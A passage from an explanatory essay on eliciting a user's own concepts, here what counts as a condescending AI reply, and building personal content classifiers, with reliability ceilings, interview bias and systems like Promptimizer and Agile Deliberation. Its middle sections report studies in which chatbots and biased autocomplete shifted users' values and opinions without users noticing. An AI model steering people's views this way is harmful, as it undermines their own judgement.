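| Boerstler and colleagues, divisive pairs | 10–14% | Departing from one's usual choice | 86–90% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 6–20% | Departing from one's usual choice | 80–94% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, offensiveness | 25.6% | Two sessions disagree | 85% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 32% | Two sessions disagree | 80% |

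The last row is approximate because participants could also call two replies "about the same", and the researchers counted that as a change.

The last two ceilings are also too high, because the formula assumes that every case is equally uncertain, and the kidney studies suggest that some cases are more uncertain than others. Suppose Joan is sure about 70% of replies and judges the other 30% at random. Two of her sessions would still disagree on 15% of replies (half of the 30%), but even a perfect filter would match her only 85% of the time, because it would match her random judgements only half the time.

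We can find a range for the ceiling that allows for this and for questions with more than two answers. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that Joan gives each possible answer to a question. Her answers in two independent sessions agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …. The best possible model always predicts her most likely answer, so it is right with probability equal to the largest p. The sum of the squares is at least the square of the largest p and at most the largest p itself. The ceiling therefore lies between her rate of agreement with herself and the square root of that rate.

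For Joan's 85%, the range is 85% to 92%. For Park and colleagues' survey, which includes questions with several options, it is 79.5% to 89%. Their best simulation without special training gave the participant's original answer 72.8% of the time, and a model trained on other people's answers to the same questions did so 75.2% of the time. Both had more room to improve than a comparison with the 79.5% would suggest.

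All this assumes that departures are independent and that the settled judgement does not change. If Joan remembers her old answers, her agreement with herself will be too high, and so will the ceiling. If her concept has changed, there is no single judgement for a model to match. Departures can also follow a pattern. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, three times over several months. The expert divided the texts in similar places but often changed the labels, and in two of the myths the same label tended to start one step earlier or later. This is only one reader, but it shows that changes can be systematic even when overall agreement is low.

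#### Ceilings for correlations

Scores on a scale have a similar limit. Under classical test theory, with errors unrelated to each other or to the true scores,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A measure with a reliability of 0.60 can't correlate above √0.60, or about 0.77, with anything else, even if the true correlation is 1 and the second measure has no error. If both measures have a reliability of 0.60, the limit is 0.60. Retest figures for repertory grids are typically about 0.60, so a model that correlates at 0.70 with somebody's grid ratings may be doing very well.

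Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. Park and colleagues' simulations correlated at 0.64 with people's answers to questions with ordered options, and the researchers raised this to 0.74 by correcting for unreliability in both the simulations and the participants. Correcting only for the participants, whose retest correlation was 0.76, gives 0.73 (0.64 / √0.76). But if Joan's concept changed between March and May, some of the difference between her judgements would reflect that change rather than unreliability, and the correction would make a filter look better than it is at matching what she thinks now.

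#### When the ceiling is low

Models usually fall short of the ceiling because they are both trained and tested on noisy answers. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant, error rates averaged 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and decision rules were both unsteady than for people who were steady in both. In three of the four sessions tested, the models for the unsteady group also got worse as time passed after training.

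Joan can raise the ceiling by judging each test reply three times, far enough apart to forget her answers, and using the majority verdict. If she departs from her settled judgement 20% of the time, the majority will be wrong only when she departs at least twice:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A perfect filter would then match about 90% of the verdicts instead of 80%. But repeating the question doesn't help with replies on which she has no settled view, because the majority of three random answers is still random. She could mark such replies as "could go either way", leave them out of the score, and decide separately whether the filter should show or hide them.

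## How the way of asking changes the answer

Asking Joan the same question several times averages out the noise in her answers, but it doesn't remove elicitation bias. If in March a set of example replies steers her towards complaining about praise, the same set will probably do so again in May, and her consistency will make the result look more trustworthy than it is. To notice the bias, someone has to ask in a different way and see whether the answer changes.

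### Which examples she compares

Suppose a developer suspects that Joan dislikes praise and shows her replies A, B and D from her grid. A and D cheer her on, while B just tells her the dose is too high, so she will almost certainly say something about being patted on the head. If the developer shows her A, C and E instead, she may say that A and E could be for anybody, because A explains what insulin is and E tells her to keep it in the fridge, while C takes account of her last kidney test. Both constructs are hers, but a developer who used only sets like the first would end up with the praise-only filter that misses reply E.

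Kelly used this effect on purpose. *The Repertory Grid* (Yorke, 1983) describes his "Threat sort", which gave clients an opening to talk about threat by having them compare a brother, a former friend and a threatening person. That makes sense for a therapist who already has a theory about the client, but it can't show whether threat would have come up without the prompt.

Very different examples tend to produce vague constructs. If Joan compared a reply about dosage, a recipe and a forum argument, she might say only that two of them were "useful". Yorke expects the same problem when people sort all the examples at once, because each distinction has to apply to every example.

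A label can also depend on what the example is compared with. Kilwinger and van Dam found that Ugandan farmers described a large-scale farmer as "far away" compared with a neighbor, but "close by" compared with a nursery. Joan might likewise call reply F "cushioned" when comparing it with B and "blunt" when comparing it with D, which would look like a contradiction to anyone who saw only the labels.

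The order of the sets may also matter. In 1974, Bender had 60 junior social workers compare people three at a time, with "self" in every set. When a set also kept a second person from the previous one, the new construct tended to be less important. Yorke was not very convinced, partly because Bender counted a construct as important if it fitted the main pattern in the grid, which may only mean that it resembled many of the others. But Yorke found that some sets left people stuck, and that switching to three new elements often helped them continue.

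### Asking for an opposite or a difference

Once Joan has said that two replies treat her as capable, the interviewer can ask for the opposite or ask how the third reply is different. Epting and colleagues got cleaner pairs by asking for the opposite, but Yorke warns that these may not be the distinctions people make in real life. Asking for a difference may get closer to real-life distinctions, but it risks leaving gaps in the grid where a construct doesn't apply.

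Later experiments comparing the two wordings found that asking for a difference also produced more varied constructs, with less negative opposite ends. This could affect Joan's filter. If asked for the opposite of "treats me as capable", she might say "treats me like an idiot". Few replies are that bad, so most of her ratings would bunch near the good end and the filter would have little to hide. If asked how the third reply is different, she might say "explains things I've known for twenty years", which describes a fault she actually meets. But she couldn't easily rate reply B on that scale, since it explains nothing.

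None of these results shows which wording comes closer to what a person means. Joan could answer both questions and keep both answers, but the session would take longer.

### Recalling a concern or recognizing it

To answer an open question such as "what bothers you about this reply?", Joan has to recall a concern and put it into words, whereas with a list of possible complaints she only has to recognize one. Interface designers generally prefer recognition because it is easier. *DimSteer* (2026) applies this idea to a writing tool that offers people ways to change a text, such as making it warmer or less deferential. A writer may realize that they want a less deferential message only when they see the option.

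Lists can also make people's reasoning look richer than it is. In *Online measurement of mental representation of complex spatial decision problems*, Horeni, Arentze and colleagues (2014) used the Dutch household panel to compare hard laddering, which relies on ready-made lists, with a technique that begins with open questions. The networks of reasons behind people's travel decisions were almost twice as large with hard laddering.

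The extra reasons could be real ones that people had failed to recall, or items that people accepted because they sounded sensible. The open technique was better at detecting how the attributes people considered changed with the travel situation, which favors the second explanation. If the lists had only reminded people of what mattered, they should have detected those changes at least as well. Some of the extra items may therefore be ones people would accept in any situation.

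But sometimes a list can bring out something important that people don't mention unprompted. Yorke cites a 1980 study by Kerry in which primary school teachers named the factors that mattered most for how a classroom functions, and usually didn't mention how well the pupils could read. When Kerry then gave them a checklist that included reading, they generally rated it as important. The teachers very likely cared about reading before they saw the checklist.

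### What people leave out

Yorke's own study shows how large an omission can be. Fourteen science teachers in their first year completed 27 grids. They had to satisfy their head teachers by the end of that year, and controlling a class was a crucial part of the job, especially around chemicals. Although Yorke gave them a mild prompt about classroom management, only two grids contained constructs about discipline or control, one each.

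One of those two constructs may have appeared only because a colleague next door was having trouble with a noisy class while the teacher was completing the grid. When he completed another grid in a quiet room at the end of the year, no such construct appeared, although he had just taken a pupil to the deputy head for punishment. He later told Yorke that he had serious discipline problems and knew he might not pass.

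Yorke doesn't treat this as proof that grids miss important constructs. The elements were fifteen aspects of science teaching, so some teachers may have thought the questions were about aims and subject matter. Others may have had no trouble with discipline. Someone who has only the grid can't tell whether a concern is missing because it was irrelevant or because it was urgent but seemed off the subject. Joan might think the exercise is about manners and never mention that she wants the assistant to say when it isn't sure about a dose.

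The interviewer's idea of the subject can have the same effect. In a case Bannister and Bott reported in 1973, therapists used grids to understand a couple's unsatisfactory sexual relationship. The grids did not show a crucial link to the husband's need for control at work, apparently because the therapists had treated the problem as purely sexual.

Stopping early makes omissions more likely. The most important construct in the teachers' grids tended to come late in the list, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Chance would put about 12 of the 36 most important constructs in each third, instead of 8, 12 and 16, and the usual test gives

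(8 − 12)² / 12 + (12 − 12)² / 12 + (16 − 12)² / 12 = 2.67

when it would take 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level. Still, 28 of the 36 came after the first third, so an interviewer who stopped there would usually have missed the construct that mattered most. Nor does running dry mean that a person has nothing left to say. Yorke's conversations with people during and after the grids hinted at constructs they hadn't produced.

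Kilwinger and van Dam also warn against reading too much into a gap. They distinguish three kinds of importance. An attribute is salient if it comes to mind easily, relevant if it connects to the person's values, and determinant if it affects their choice. Open questions favor salient attributes. If every reply Joan has seen gave a correct dose, she may not think to mention correctness, even though a single wrong dose would matter more to her than any amount of politeness.

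### Whether elicitation finds concepts or makes them

All this assumes that Joan already has a concept for a good interview to bring out. Kelly assumed so too, and thought people were fairly unlikely to invent constructs just to answer the question. Yorke only partly agrees. Interviewees sometimes said things like "I hadn't thought of it that way before", which Yorke took to mean that they were applying an old construct to something for the first time. Joan, for example, may have spent twenty years judging doctors by whether they treat her as capable, without judging software that way until someone gave her three replies to compare.

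Yorke thought completely new constructs were unlikely to appear in a grid. People usually form new constructs when they notice that parts of their thinking conflict and have to rebuild those parts, while a grid mostly takes distinctions apart. But even a new use of an old construct is a problem for a filter, because the grid would show that Joan can judge replies by whether they treat her as capable, but not that she does so when she reads her feed.

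Research on preferences goes further than Yorke. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form their preferences on the spot, influenced by the options in front of them. Evidence for this comes from experiments on choice blindness, such as the one in which people defended AI replies they had rejected. When Johansson and colleagues swapped photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps, according to Wu. When researchers reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed a third to a half of the reversals. The changes also influenced which faces people chose later and, in a political study, how they intended to vote. An interviewer who wrongly told Joan "so you'd like more reassurance" could therefore record a mistake and also lead her to believe it.

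People can also be wrong about their reasons without anyone deceiving them. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson where people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and people instead cited differences that didn't exist. A laddering interview would presumably have recorded those differences as attributes.

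Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, place answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no information about what a person wants, to genuine preferences. To test how much this matters for the ratings developers use to train models, they removed the least consistent raters, which changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing those raters should have had less effect. But inconsistent raters may hold different views from the rest, in which case removing them changes whose values the majority represents.

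#### The case for a concept formed on reflection

Even if Joan forms her concept during the interview, it may still be the better one to use. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this view and builds a system in which a language model helps people reflect on what they want from an AI. The paper cites consumer research in which people stated more stable and revealing preferences when they had to think about trade-offs or other points of view. Joan might start out hating all praise and end up objecting only to praise from people who have never had to inject themselves. The second concept is new, but it explains more of her reactions, and she would probably prefer a filter built on it.

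This argument is convincing only if the reflection was her own. People can also hold on to a conclusion suggested by a leading question, so a stable concept isn't necessarily a good one. A better sign is that she reaches much the same concept from different examples and questions, and that it correctly predicts how she judges new replies. Choice blindness shows that people can accept a preference they never expressed, but it doesn't show that every preference they form in an interview is arbitrary.

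### When a language model does the asking

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly judged AI-led interviews by what they produce. In a pilot study for *AInterviewer* (2026), for example, AI and human interviewers asked students how they sought help at university. The AI interviewer collected significantly more text, mainly because it came up with questions faster. Answers to the human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 against 3.5), but the difference wasn't significant. Neither the amount of text nor its specificity would reveal bias, because the interviewer could have suggested even a long and specific answer.

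A standard prompt can also make every interview miss the same concerns. The AI interviewer in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* reworded its ten main questions for each person, but the prompt fixed the ten topics. This makes people's answers easier to compare, but a concern outside those topics comes up only if the person raises it or a follow-up question happens to touch on it, much as discipline did with Yorke's teachers.

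#### A neutral conversation that shifted people's values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether an AI can influence people's values without trying to. They gave 200 US adults three dilemmas from real people, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. For each dilemma, participants wrote advice and then completed a values questionnaire, with different questions each time. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models' instructions described them as thinking partners and told them not to promote values or recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

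After the conversation, people gave more priority to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. All three models shifted people in much the same direction. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared. People's opinions of the AI didn't predict how much they had shifted, so you couldn't find out whether the chatbot had influenced Joan by asking her if it seemed fair.

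The cause is less clear. The people who had a conversation spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so Rahman and colleagues can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from that of the extra time. Unlike the fixed text, the models could also bring up new considerations. Whatever the cause, what Joan says straight after a long chat about her values may not be what she would say the next day.

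#### Suggestions that arrive while people write

Autocomplete seems to affect opinions as well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, and some had an assistant that kept suggesting phrases in favor of it. Those people ended up nearly half a point closer to the position in its suggestions, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone (Dolan, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2026). Showing people a list of the same arguments before they started writing had a weaker effect.

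About 30% of the people given the writing assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured people's opinions weeks in advance and found that these opinions later moved towards the assistant's position on subjects such as the death penalty. Warning people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Most people thought the assistant was balanced.

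Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with a similar assistant, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had finished working out their own ideas. People then spent their effort deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion, and built on it if they did. Topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after allowing for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

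Suppose Joan starts typing "this reply is condescending because" into a feedback box, and the box suggests "it oversimplifies things". That may be true, so she accepts it and adds an example. The developer receives the complaint as Joan's own, though she might never have mentioned oversimplification without the suggestion.

Both studies deliberately used biased assistants and dealt with public issues, not with what a person means by a word. Someone with twenty years of experience with diabetes may be harder to influence about insulin than most people are about school tests. None of these experiments had an AI interview people about a concept like Joan's and then checked whether a differently worded interview found the same concept.

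### Reducing the bias

Joan can limit the effect of the examples by comparing them in a balanced design, in which every pair of replies appears together equally often. For her six replies, ten sets are enough:

CDE, ABC, ADF, BEF, ACE, BCF, ABD, CDF, AEF, BDE

Each reply appears five times and each pair twice. Consecutive sets share only one reply, which avoids the repetition that Bender worried about. But the number of sets grows quickly as replies are added. Fifteen replies need at least 35 sets for every pair to appear together once. Yorke found full designs too long for the teachers and used half of one, which showed each element equally often but not each pair. A balanced design also can't make up for a poor selection of replies. For example, Joan won't complain about caveats if none of the six replies buries its advice in them.

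Open questions should come before lists, so that the list can't influence the user's first answers. Hadler (2025) found that people who answered open follow-up questions later in a survey were more likely to pick up cues from the questions in between. Follow-up questions with set answers didn't have this problem. Joan could describe her complaints in her own words, then look through a list for anything she forgot. The two sets of answers should be kept separate, and the list should include a few complaints she is unlikely to have. If she ticks most of those too, her other ticks are weak evidence of what bothers her.

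Follow-up questions should be neutral, such as "What makes you say that?" rather than "Was it the praise?" *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites a study by Barari and colleagues, which found that AI follow-up questions made answers more specific but increased the burden on respondents and the number who dropped out. Neutral questions are poor at uncovering omissions, as Yorke's mild prompt showed. An interviewer who knows a lot about diabetes is more likely to notice that Joan hasn't mentioned uncertain doses, but also more likely to suggest answers to her. The interviewer could save specific questions about omissions for the end and mark the answers as prompted.

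If Joan types her answers, the feedback box shouldn't complete her sentences. Telling her about the AI's biases would protect her less. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people relied less on an assistant's suggestions after seeing a description of its values. But in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, even people who accepted no suggestions changed their opinions, so relying less on them may not be enough to keep the AI from influencing her answers.

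The most thorough check is a second method with different biases. After a grid or an interview, someone could look at which forum posts Joan has hidden, or ask her a few days later to judge new replies without any AI involved. This takes roughly twice the effort, and the two methods may disagree. If "talks down to me" comes up in both, it is unlikely to be a product of one question. If a complaint about caveats comes up only when she sees a list, she could judge ten pairs of replies that differ only in their caveats before anyone adds the complaint to the filter.

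## Turning a concept into a classifier

Joan's forum filter has to judge posts she has never seen, without asking her. Engineers in the 1980s had a similar problem with expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to new cases. Getting that knowledge from the specialist was the slow part, and some engineers used Kelly's methods to speed it up. *Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* (Boose, 1984) described a program that interviewed the expert, analysed the answers and helped produce a first working prototype in about two hours. In 1980, Shaw and Gaines had already published ways of extracting rules from grids.

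Such rules take the form "if an example is X, it is also Y", and Joan's grid contains one. The replies she rated 1 or 2 on "could be for anybody" are the same replies she rated 1 or 2 on "talks down to me". With only six replies, this could easily be a coincidence. People who built these tools knew that a spurious correlation in a grid could produce a wrong rule.

### How to score a filter

Suppose Joan has judged 200 posts and found 20 of them condescending. Her filter hides 24 posts, and she agrees about 12. Its precision, the share of hidden posts that she wanted hidden, is 12/24, or 0.50. Its recall, the share of condescending posts that it caught, is 12/20, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two:

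F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 = 0.55

A filter needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it hid all 200 posts, its recall would be 1, but its precision would be 0.10 and its F1 only 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be misleading here. Joan's filter makes 20 mistakes on 200 posts (12 wrongly hidden and 8 missed), so it is 90% accurate. But a filter that hid nothing would also be 90% accurate, because 180 of the posts are fine.

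### Labels, rules and descriptions

Joan could build her filter in three ways. She could label posts and let a model learn the pattern, or write rules, such as hiding any post that contains "you've got this". Or she could describe what she means to a language model and have it judge each post.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers to try all three. The participants imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral and attracted many comments. They first labelled a set of comments by their own standards, to serve as the answer key. As the participants built their classifiers, the researchers saved a copy every 30 seconds to see how quickly each one improved.

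Describing the concept to a language model gave the best results overall, but participants had no clear favorite among the three methods, and their preferences depended on the situation. For example, labelling is easier than writing a description if Joan recognizes condescension but can't define it, while a rule is quicker than either if one stock phrase annoys her.

The order of the tasks may have favoured the written descriptions. Participants described what they wanted after they had labelled comments from the same collection and thought about where to draw the line. Joan would find it harder to write a good description on her first day.

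All three methods became difficult when people tried to improve a classifier that already worked fairly well. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, review the reasons. Rules are easy to read, but people struggle to translate an abstract preference into rules and to update them. A model trained on labels doesn't show why it made a mistake, so the user can only label more examples. People who had written a description often tried to fix it by pasting in examples the model had got wrong or by making the description more rule-like. Language models also sometimes classified identical content differently, which frustrated users. If Joan edits her description and a post disappears from her feed, she can't be sure her edit was the reason.

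#### Revising a description

The Promptimizer system makes such revisions easier. The filter consists of a short description, a list of things that count, a list of things that don't, and four examples. The user starts by labelling examples that the language model classifies inconsistently. This saves a lot of effort when the target is rare. Hate speech, for instance, makes up less than 2% of Twitter posts according to research that Wang and colleagues cite, so someone who labelled 100 random posts would probably see one or two cases.

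Later, when the user notices mistakes, the system groups them into patterns and asks the user which patterns matter most. It then suggests changes to the relevant item on one of the lists and leaves the rest of the description alone. The language model judges comments in batches of five, repeats each batch five times in random order, and takes the majority verdict. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct a misunderstanding of the concept.

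In an experiment with 16 social media users, everyone preferred Promptimizer to a fully automatic system for revising a filter, although the two systems' filters performed about equally well. Ten YouTube creators then used a version of Promptimizer for three weeks, and six kept using it or expressed interest in doing so. The main benefit was therefore control rather than better scores. That control could still matter to Joan, because if she stops minding praise from other patients, she can find the line about praise and change it.

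### Two systems from 2023

Older systems used weaker models, so their scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. But two of them are still useful for deciding whose judgements a classifier needs and how to use a handful of examples.

In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), 14 volunteers each built a classifier for one type of image. Some types were fairly objective, such as "pie chart", and others subjective, such as "gourmet tuna". The researchers provided a name and a brief description, and the volunteers decided which images counted. The volunteer for "stop sign", for example, accepted real signs in traffic but rejected drawings and stickers.

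Each volunteer began by typing phrases for what belonged in the concept and what didn't, and the system found matching images. The volunteer marked 100 of them "yes" or "no", taking under two seconds each, and the system trained a small neural network on the answers. It then searched ten million unlabelled images for those where the network's predictions were least certain, had the volunteer label another 100, and trained the network again. Choosing uncertain cases to label is called active learning. Five of these rounds brought the total to 600 labels, and the whole process took about 24 minutes.

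After the first 100 labels, the classifiers were only about as good as one given only the concept's name. After 600, they were 16% better on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall.

Stretcu and colleagues also trained classifiers on labels from paid crowd workers, who followed the volunteers' written instructions. On the seven hardest concepts, 600 labels from the volunteer gave better results than 3,000 from the crowd. The crowd probably had different concepts from the volunteers, because five times as many labels should have made up for much of any carelessness. Each concept had only one volunteer, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it suggests that Joan shouldn't have other people do her labelling, even with written instructions.

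#### Answering questions about ten emails

*BYOC* ("Build Your Own Classifier"; Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) needed far fewer labels. Thirty people sorted their own emails into important and unimportant. For each of ten training emails, a language model asked three questions about the user's criteria, predicted a category and explained why. The user then entered the correct category and corrected the explanation if necessary. After each email, the model updated its written descriptions of the two categories. Another model later used only these descriptions to sort new emails.

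| What the model had to work with | Accuracy on new emails |
|---|---|
| The user's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71.0% |
| Plus labelled examples | 74.7% |
| Plus the user's explanations | 74.7% |
| Plus the questions and answers | 76.7% |
| BYOC's descriptions | 90.0% |

Only 36% of the emails were important, so a classifier that labeled everything unimportant would have been about 64% accurate. The users' own descriptions were barely more accurate. Some users said the questions reminded them of cases they had forgotten.

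But accuracy reached only 76.7% when the researchers added the questions and answers directly to the prompt. It improved much more when they condensed the same sort of information into a description. If this also holds for newer models, Joan would do better to turn her grid and interview notes into a short definition than to paste them all into a prompt.

Bohra and colleagues also trained a single model on everybody's training emails, and it reached 78.3%. They attribute BYOC's advantage to personal differences in what counts as important. That is probably part of the reason, but the shared model was also much smaller and of a different type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personalization.

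The 90% accuracy is an average over 300 test emails, ten from each person. Ten emails are too few to measure accuracy precisely for one person. If a classifier gets nine of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. During training, users also saw the model's prediction before they gave their own answer, which could have biased their answers.

### Agile Deliberation

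Both of these systems are designed for users who already know roughly what they want. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) designed a system for people who are still working it out. They studied 20 definitions written by professional content moderators and interviewed five moderators. The moderators usually broke a concept into parts first, then looked for borderline images that would expose gaps in the definition. The moderators found the second step slow and frustrating.

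Agile Deliberation helps with both steps. For "healthy food", one of the concepts in the study, it works like this:

1. The system checks whether the concept combines several simpler ones, and if so splits it into at most three. "People exercising", for example, becomes "people" and "exercise".
2. It suggests categories that might belong, such as fresh fruit, and categories that might not, such as fried fast food, with sample images of each. The user decides which to include, exclude or ignore, and this produces the first written definition.
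3. A language model reads the definition and writes search queries for cases that it leaves unclear, such as salads with heavy mayonnaise dressing. The system retrieves 50 to 100 images for each query, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by visual similarity.
4. The system chooses one group, then picks out a few images that are ambiguous for the same reason. The user might therefore see several healthy dishes with creamy sauces and have to decide how much sauce is too much.
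5. The user labels the images. Where the classifier disagrees, the user briefly explains why it is wrong.
6. A language model writes several new versions of the definition to take account of these explanations. The system keeps the version with the highest F1 on all the labels so far, and the user can edit it. Steps 4 to 6 then repeat.

In step 4, the system has to balance groups that have been useful before against ones it has hardly tried. It picks the group with the highest value of

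average usefulness so far + β × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current round, n is how often the user has seen that group, and β controls how much the system explores. A group counts as useful if, for example, it led the user to correct many of the classifier's errors. Suppose Joan had a version for posts, with β set to 0.5. By round 5, she has seen a group about praise three times, with an average usefulness of 0.5, and a group about caveats once, with a usefulness of 0.3. The formula gives 0.87 for praise and 0.93 for caveats, so she sees caveats next.

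Agile Modeling would instead have chosen the images that the classifier gave a probability near one half. Wang and colleagues avoided this because models that judge images from written prompts are often confident about images people find ambiguous and unsure about ones people find easy.

Their approach relies on a language model to identify what might be ambiguous, so its questions may never cover something only Joan cares about, such as being told to keep her insulin in the fridge. Using real images from the user's target collection helps a little, but the model still generates the search queries.

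#### What the 18 sessions showed

Nine people without professional moderation experience each took part in two 90-minute sessions. They used the new system, Agile Deliberation, for one concept and manual deliberation for the other. In manual deliberation, participants searched for borderline images and revised the definition themselves. The second concept was "paid to play", meaning clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After working on the definition for about 45 minutes, participants labelled 200 new images to test the classifier.

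The researchers compared each participant's classifier with two automatic ones. The first used only the participant's initial description. The second used *Modeling Collaborator* (2024), a system in which a language model breaks the concept into simpler questions without consulting the user. For "gourmet tuna", it might ask whether the picture shows ahi tuna, which suggests that the picture fits the concept, or a can or a sandwich, which suggests that it doesn't.

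The average F1 scores were:

| Concept | Participants used | Initial description | Automatic breakdown | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play | Manual deliberation | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food | Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food | Manual deliberation | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues report that Agile Deliberation's F1 was 7.5% higher than automatic breakdown's and more than 3% higher than manual deliberation's. These percentages are F1 points, so 7.5% means a difference of about 0.075. The second figure compares how much each group improved on its initial description. For "paid to play", F1 rose 11 points with Agile Deliberation and 8 with manual deliberation.

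For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation raised the score by 10 points, while manual deliberation lowered it by 3. But the manual group's initial descriptions already scored 0.82, perhaps because these participants had a conventional idea of healthy food, and this left little room for improvement. The Agile Deliberation group's initial descriptions scored 0.48, with a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.33, meaning that the classifier accepted almost everything these participants considered healthy but also much that they didn't.

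The advantage over manual deliberation is also less clear with other models. When the researchers gave the finished "paid to play" definitions to two smaller models, manual deliberation improved the scores by 15 and 12 points, and Agile Deliberation improved them by 6 and 10. The study had only nine participants, divided between two concepts, so I wouldn't treat a three-point difference as strong evidence for either method.

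The case for involving the user at all is stronger, since Agile Deliberation beat automatic breakdown on both concepts. But its best average was 0.59, with precision of 0.57 and recall of 0.63. If Joan's filter performed like that, 43% of the posts it hid would be ones she wanted to see, and it would miss 37% of the posts she wanted hidden. Some of these errors may come from noise in participants' own labels.

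Participants found that Agile Deliberation took less effort and was less stressful, and all of them preferred it. One participant working manually said of finding test cases alone, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions". But participants felt only slightly more successful with Agile Deliberation, and found writing a comprehensive definition hardly any easier.

### Using the grid as training data

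Joan already has a table of replies with ratings on several constructs, so it is tempting to train a classifier on it directly. One type of model seems made for this. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, works in two steps:

concept scores = g(post)

verdict = f(concept scores)

The first step scores the post on a set of named concepts, and the second combines those scores into a verdict, often using a weighted sum with a cut-off. The scores are a bottleneck because nothing else about the post can influence the verdict. This makes mistakes easier to trace. If the filter hid a post because it scored high on "pats me on the head", Joan could correct that score and see whether the verdict changed.

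To train such a model, a developer needs a table with a row for each example, a column for each concept, and a final verdict. If we turn Joan's grid on its side and use "talks down to me" as the verdict, it has exactly this form:

| Reply | Pats me on the head (1) – gets on with the answer (5) | Blunt (1) – cushioned (5) | Could be for anybody (1) – written for someone with my history (5) | Verdict |
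|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | Talks down |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 | Fine |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | Fine |
| D | 1 | 5 | 2 | Talks down |
| E | 4 | 2 | 2 | Talks down |
| F | 3 | 3 | 5 | Fine |

Six rows aren't enough to determine how to combine the concepts. One rule that fits all six verdicts hides any reply that scores 2 or less on "could be for anybody". Another adds that score to the one for "pats me on the head" and hides the reply if the total is 7 or less. Suppose a new reply says "You're a superstar! Given your last kidney test, try two units less", and scores 5 for taking account of her history and 1 for patting her on the head. The first rule shows it and the second hides it, and nothing in the grid indicates which is right.

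A full-sized grid doesn't solve the problem, because it usually has more constructs as well as more elements. With 12 replies and 11 constructs besides the verdict, a weighted sum has 12 numbers to adjust, the 11 weights and a constant. Twelve equations with 12 unknowns almost always have an exact solution, so the model could fit the verdicts perfectly even if Joan had chosen them by tossing a coin. A perfect fit to a dozen elements is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything. Even with 24 replies, it could fit random verdicts about half the time, according to a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965.

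Joan could get around this by keeping the constructs from the grid and collecting new examples. A language model would score several hundred posts on each construct, and she would only say whether to hide or show each post. Comparing the model's scores for her original replies with the ratings in her grid would help check whether it applies "pats me on the head" the way she does. But changing the weights on the constructs can't make up for one that her grid left out.

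If a user has only a dozen examples, it makes more sense to use them to write a description of the concept. Ten emails were enough for BYOC because the language model already contained a great deal of information about emails, so the examples only had to show what the user considered important.

### Choosing from a fixed list of values

Joan could avoid all this work by choosing from values that somebody else has already turned into classifiers. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that reorders a person's feed on X (formerly Twitter) using a library of 78 values, such as "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Care, compassion, empathy". The user gives each chosen value a positive weight to see more of it or a negative weight to see less. A language model scores each post on each of these values as 0 (absent), 1 (weakly present) or 2 (strongly present). The post's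 final score is the sum of each value's score times its weight.

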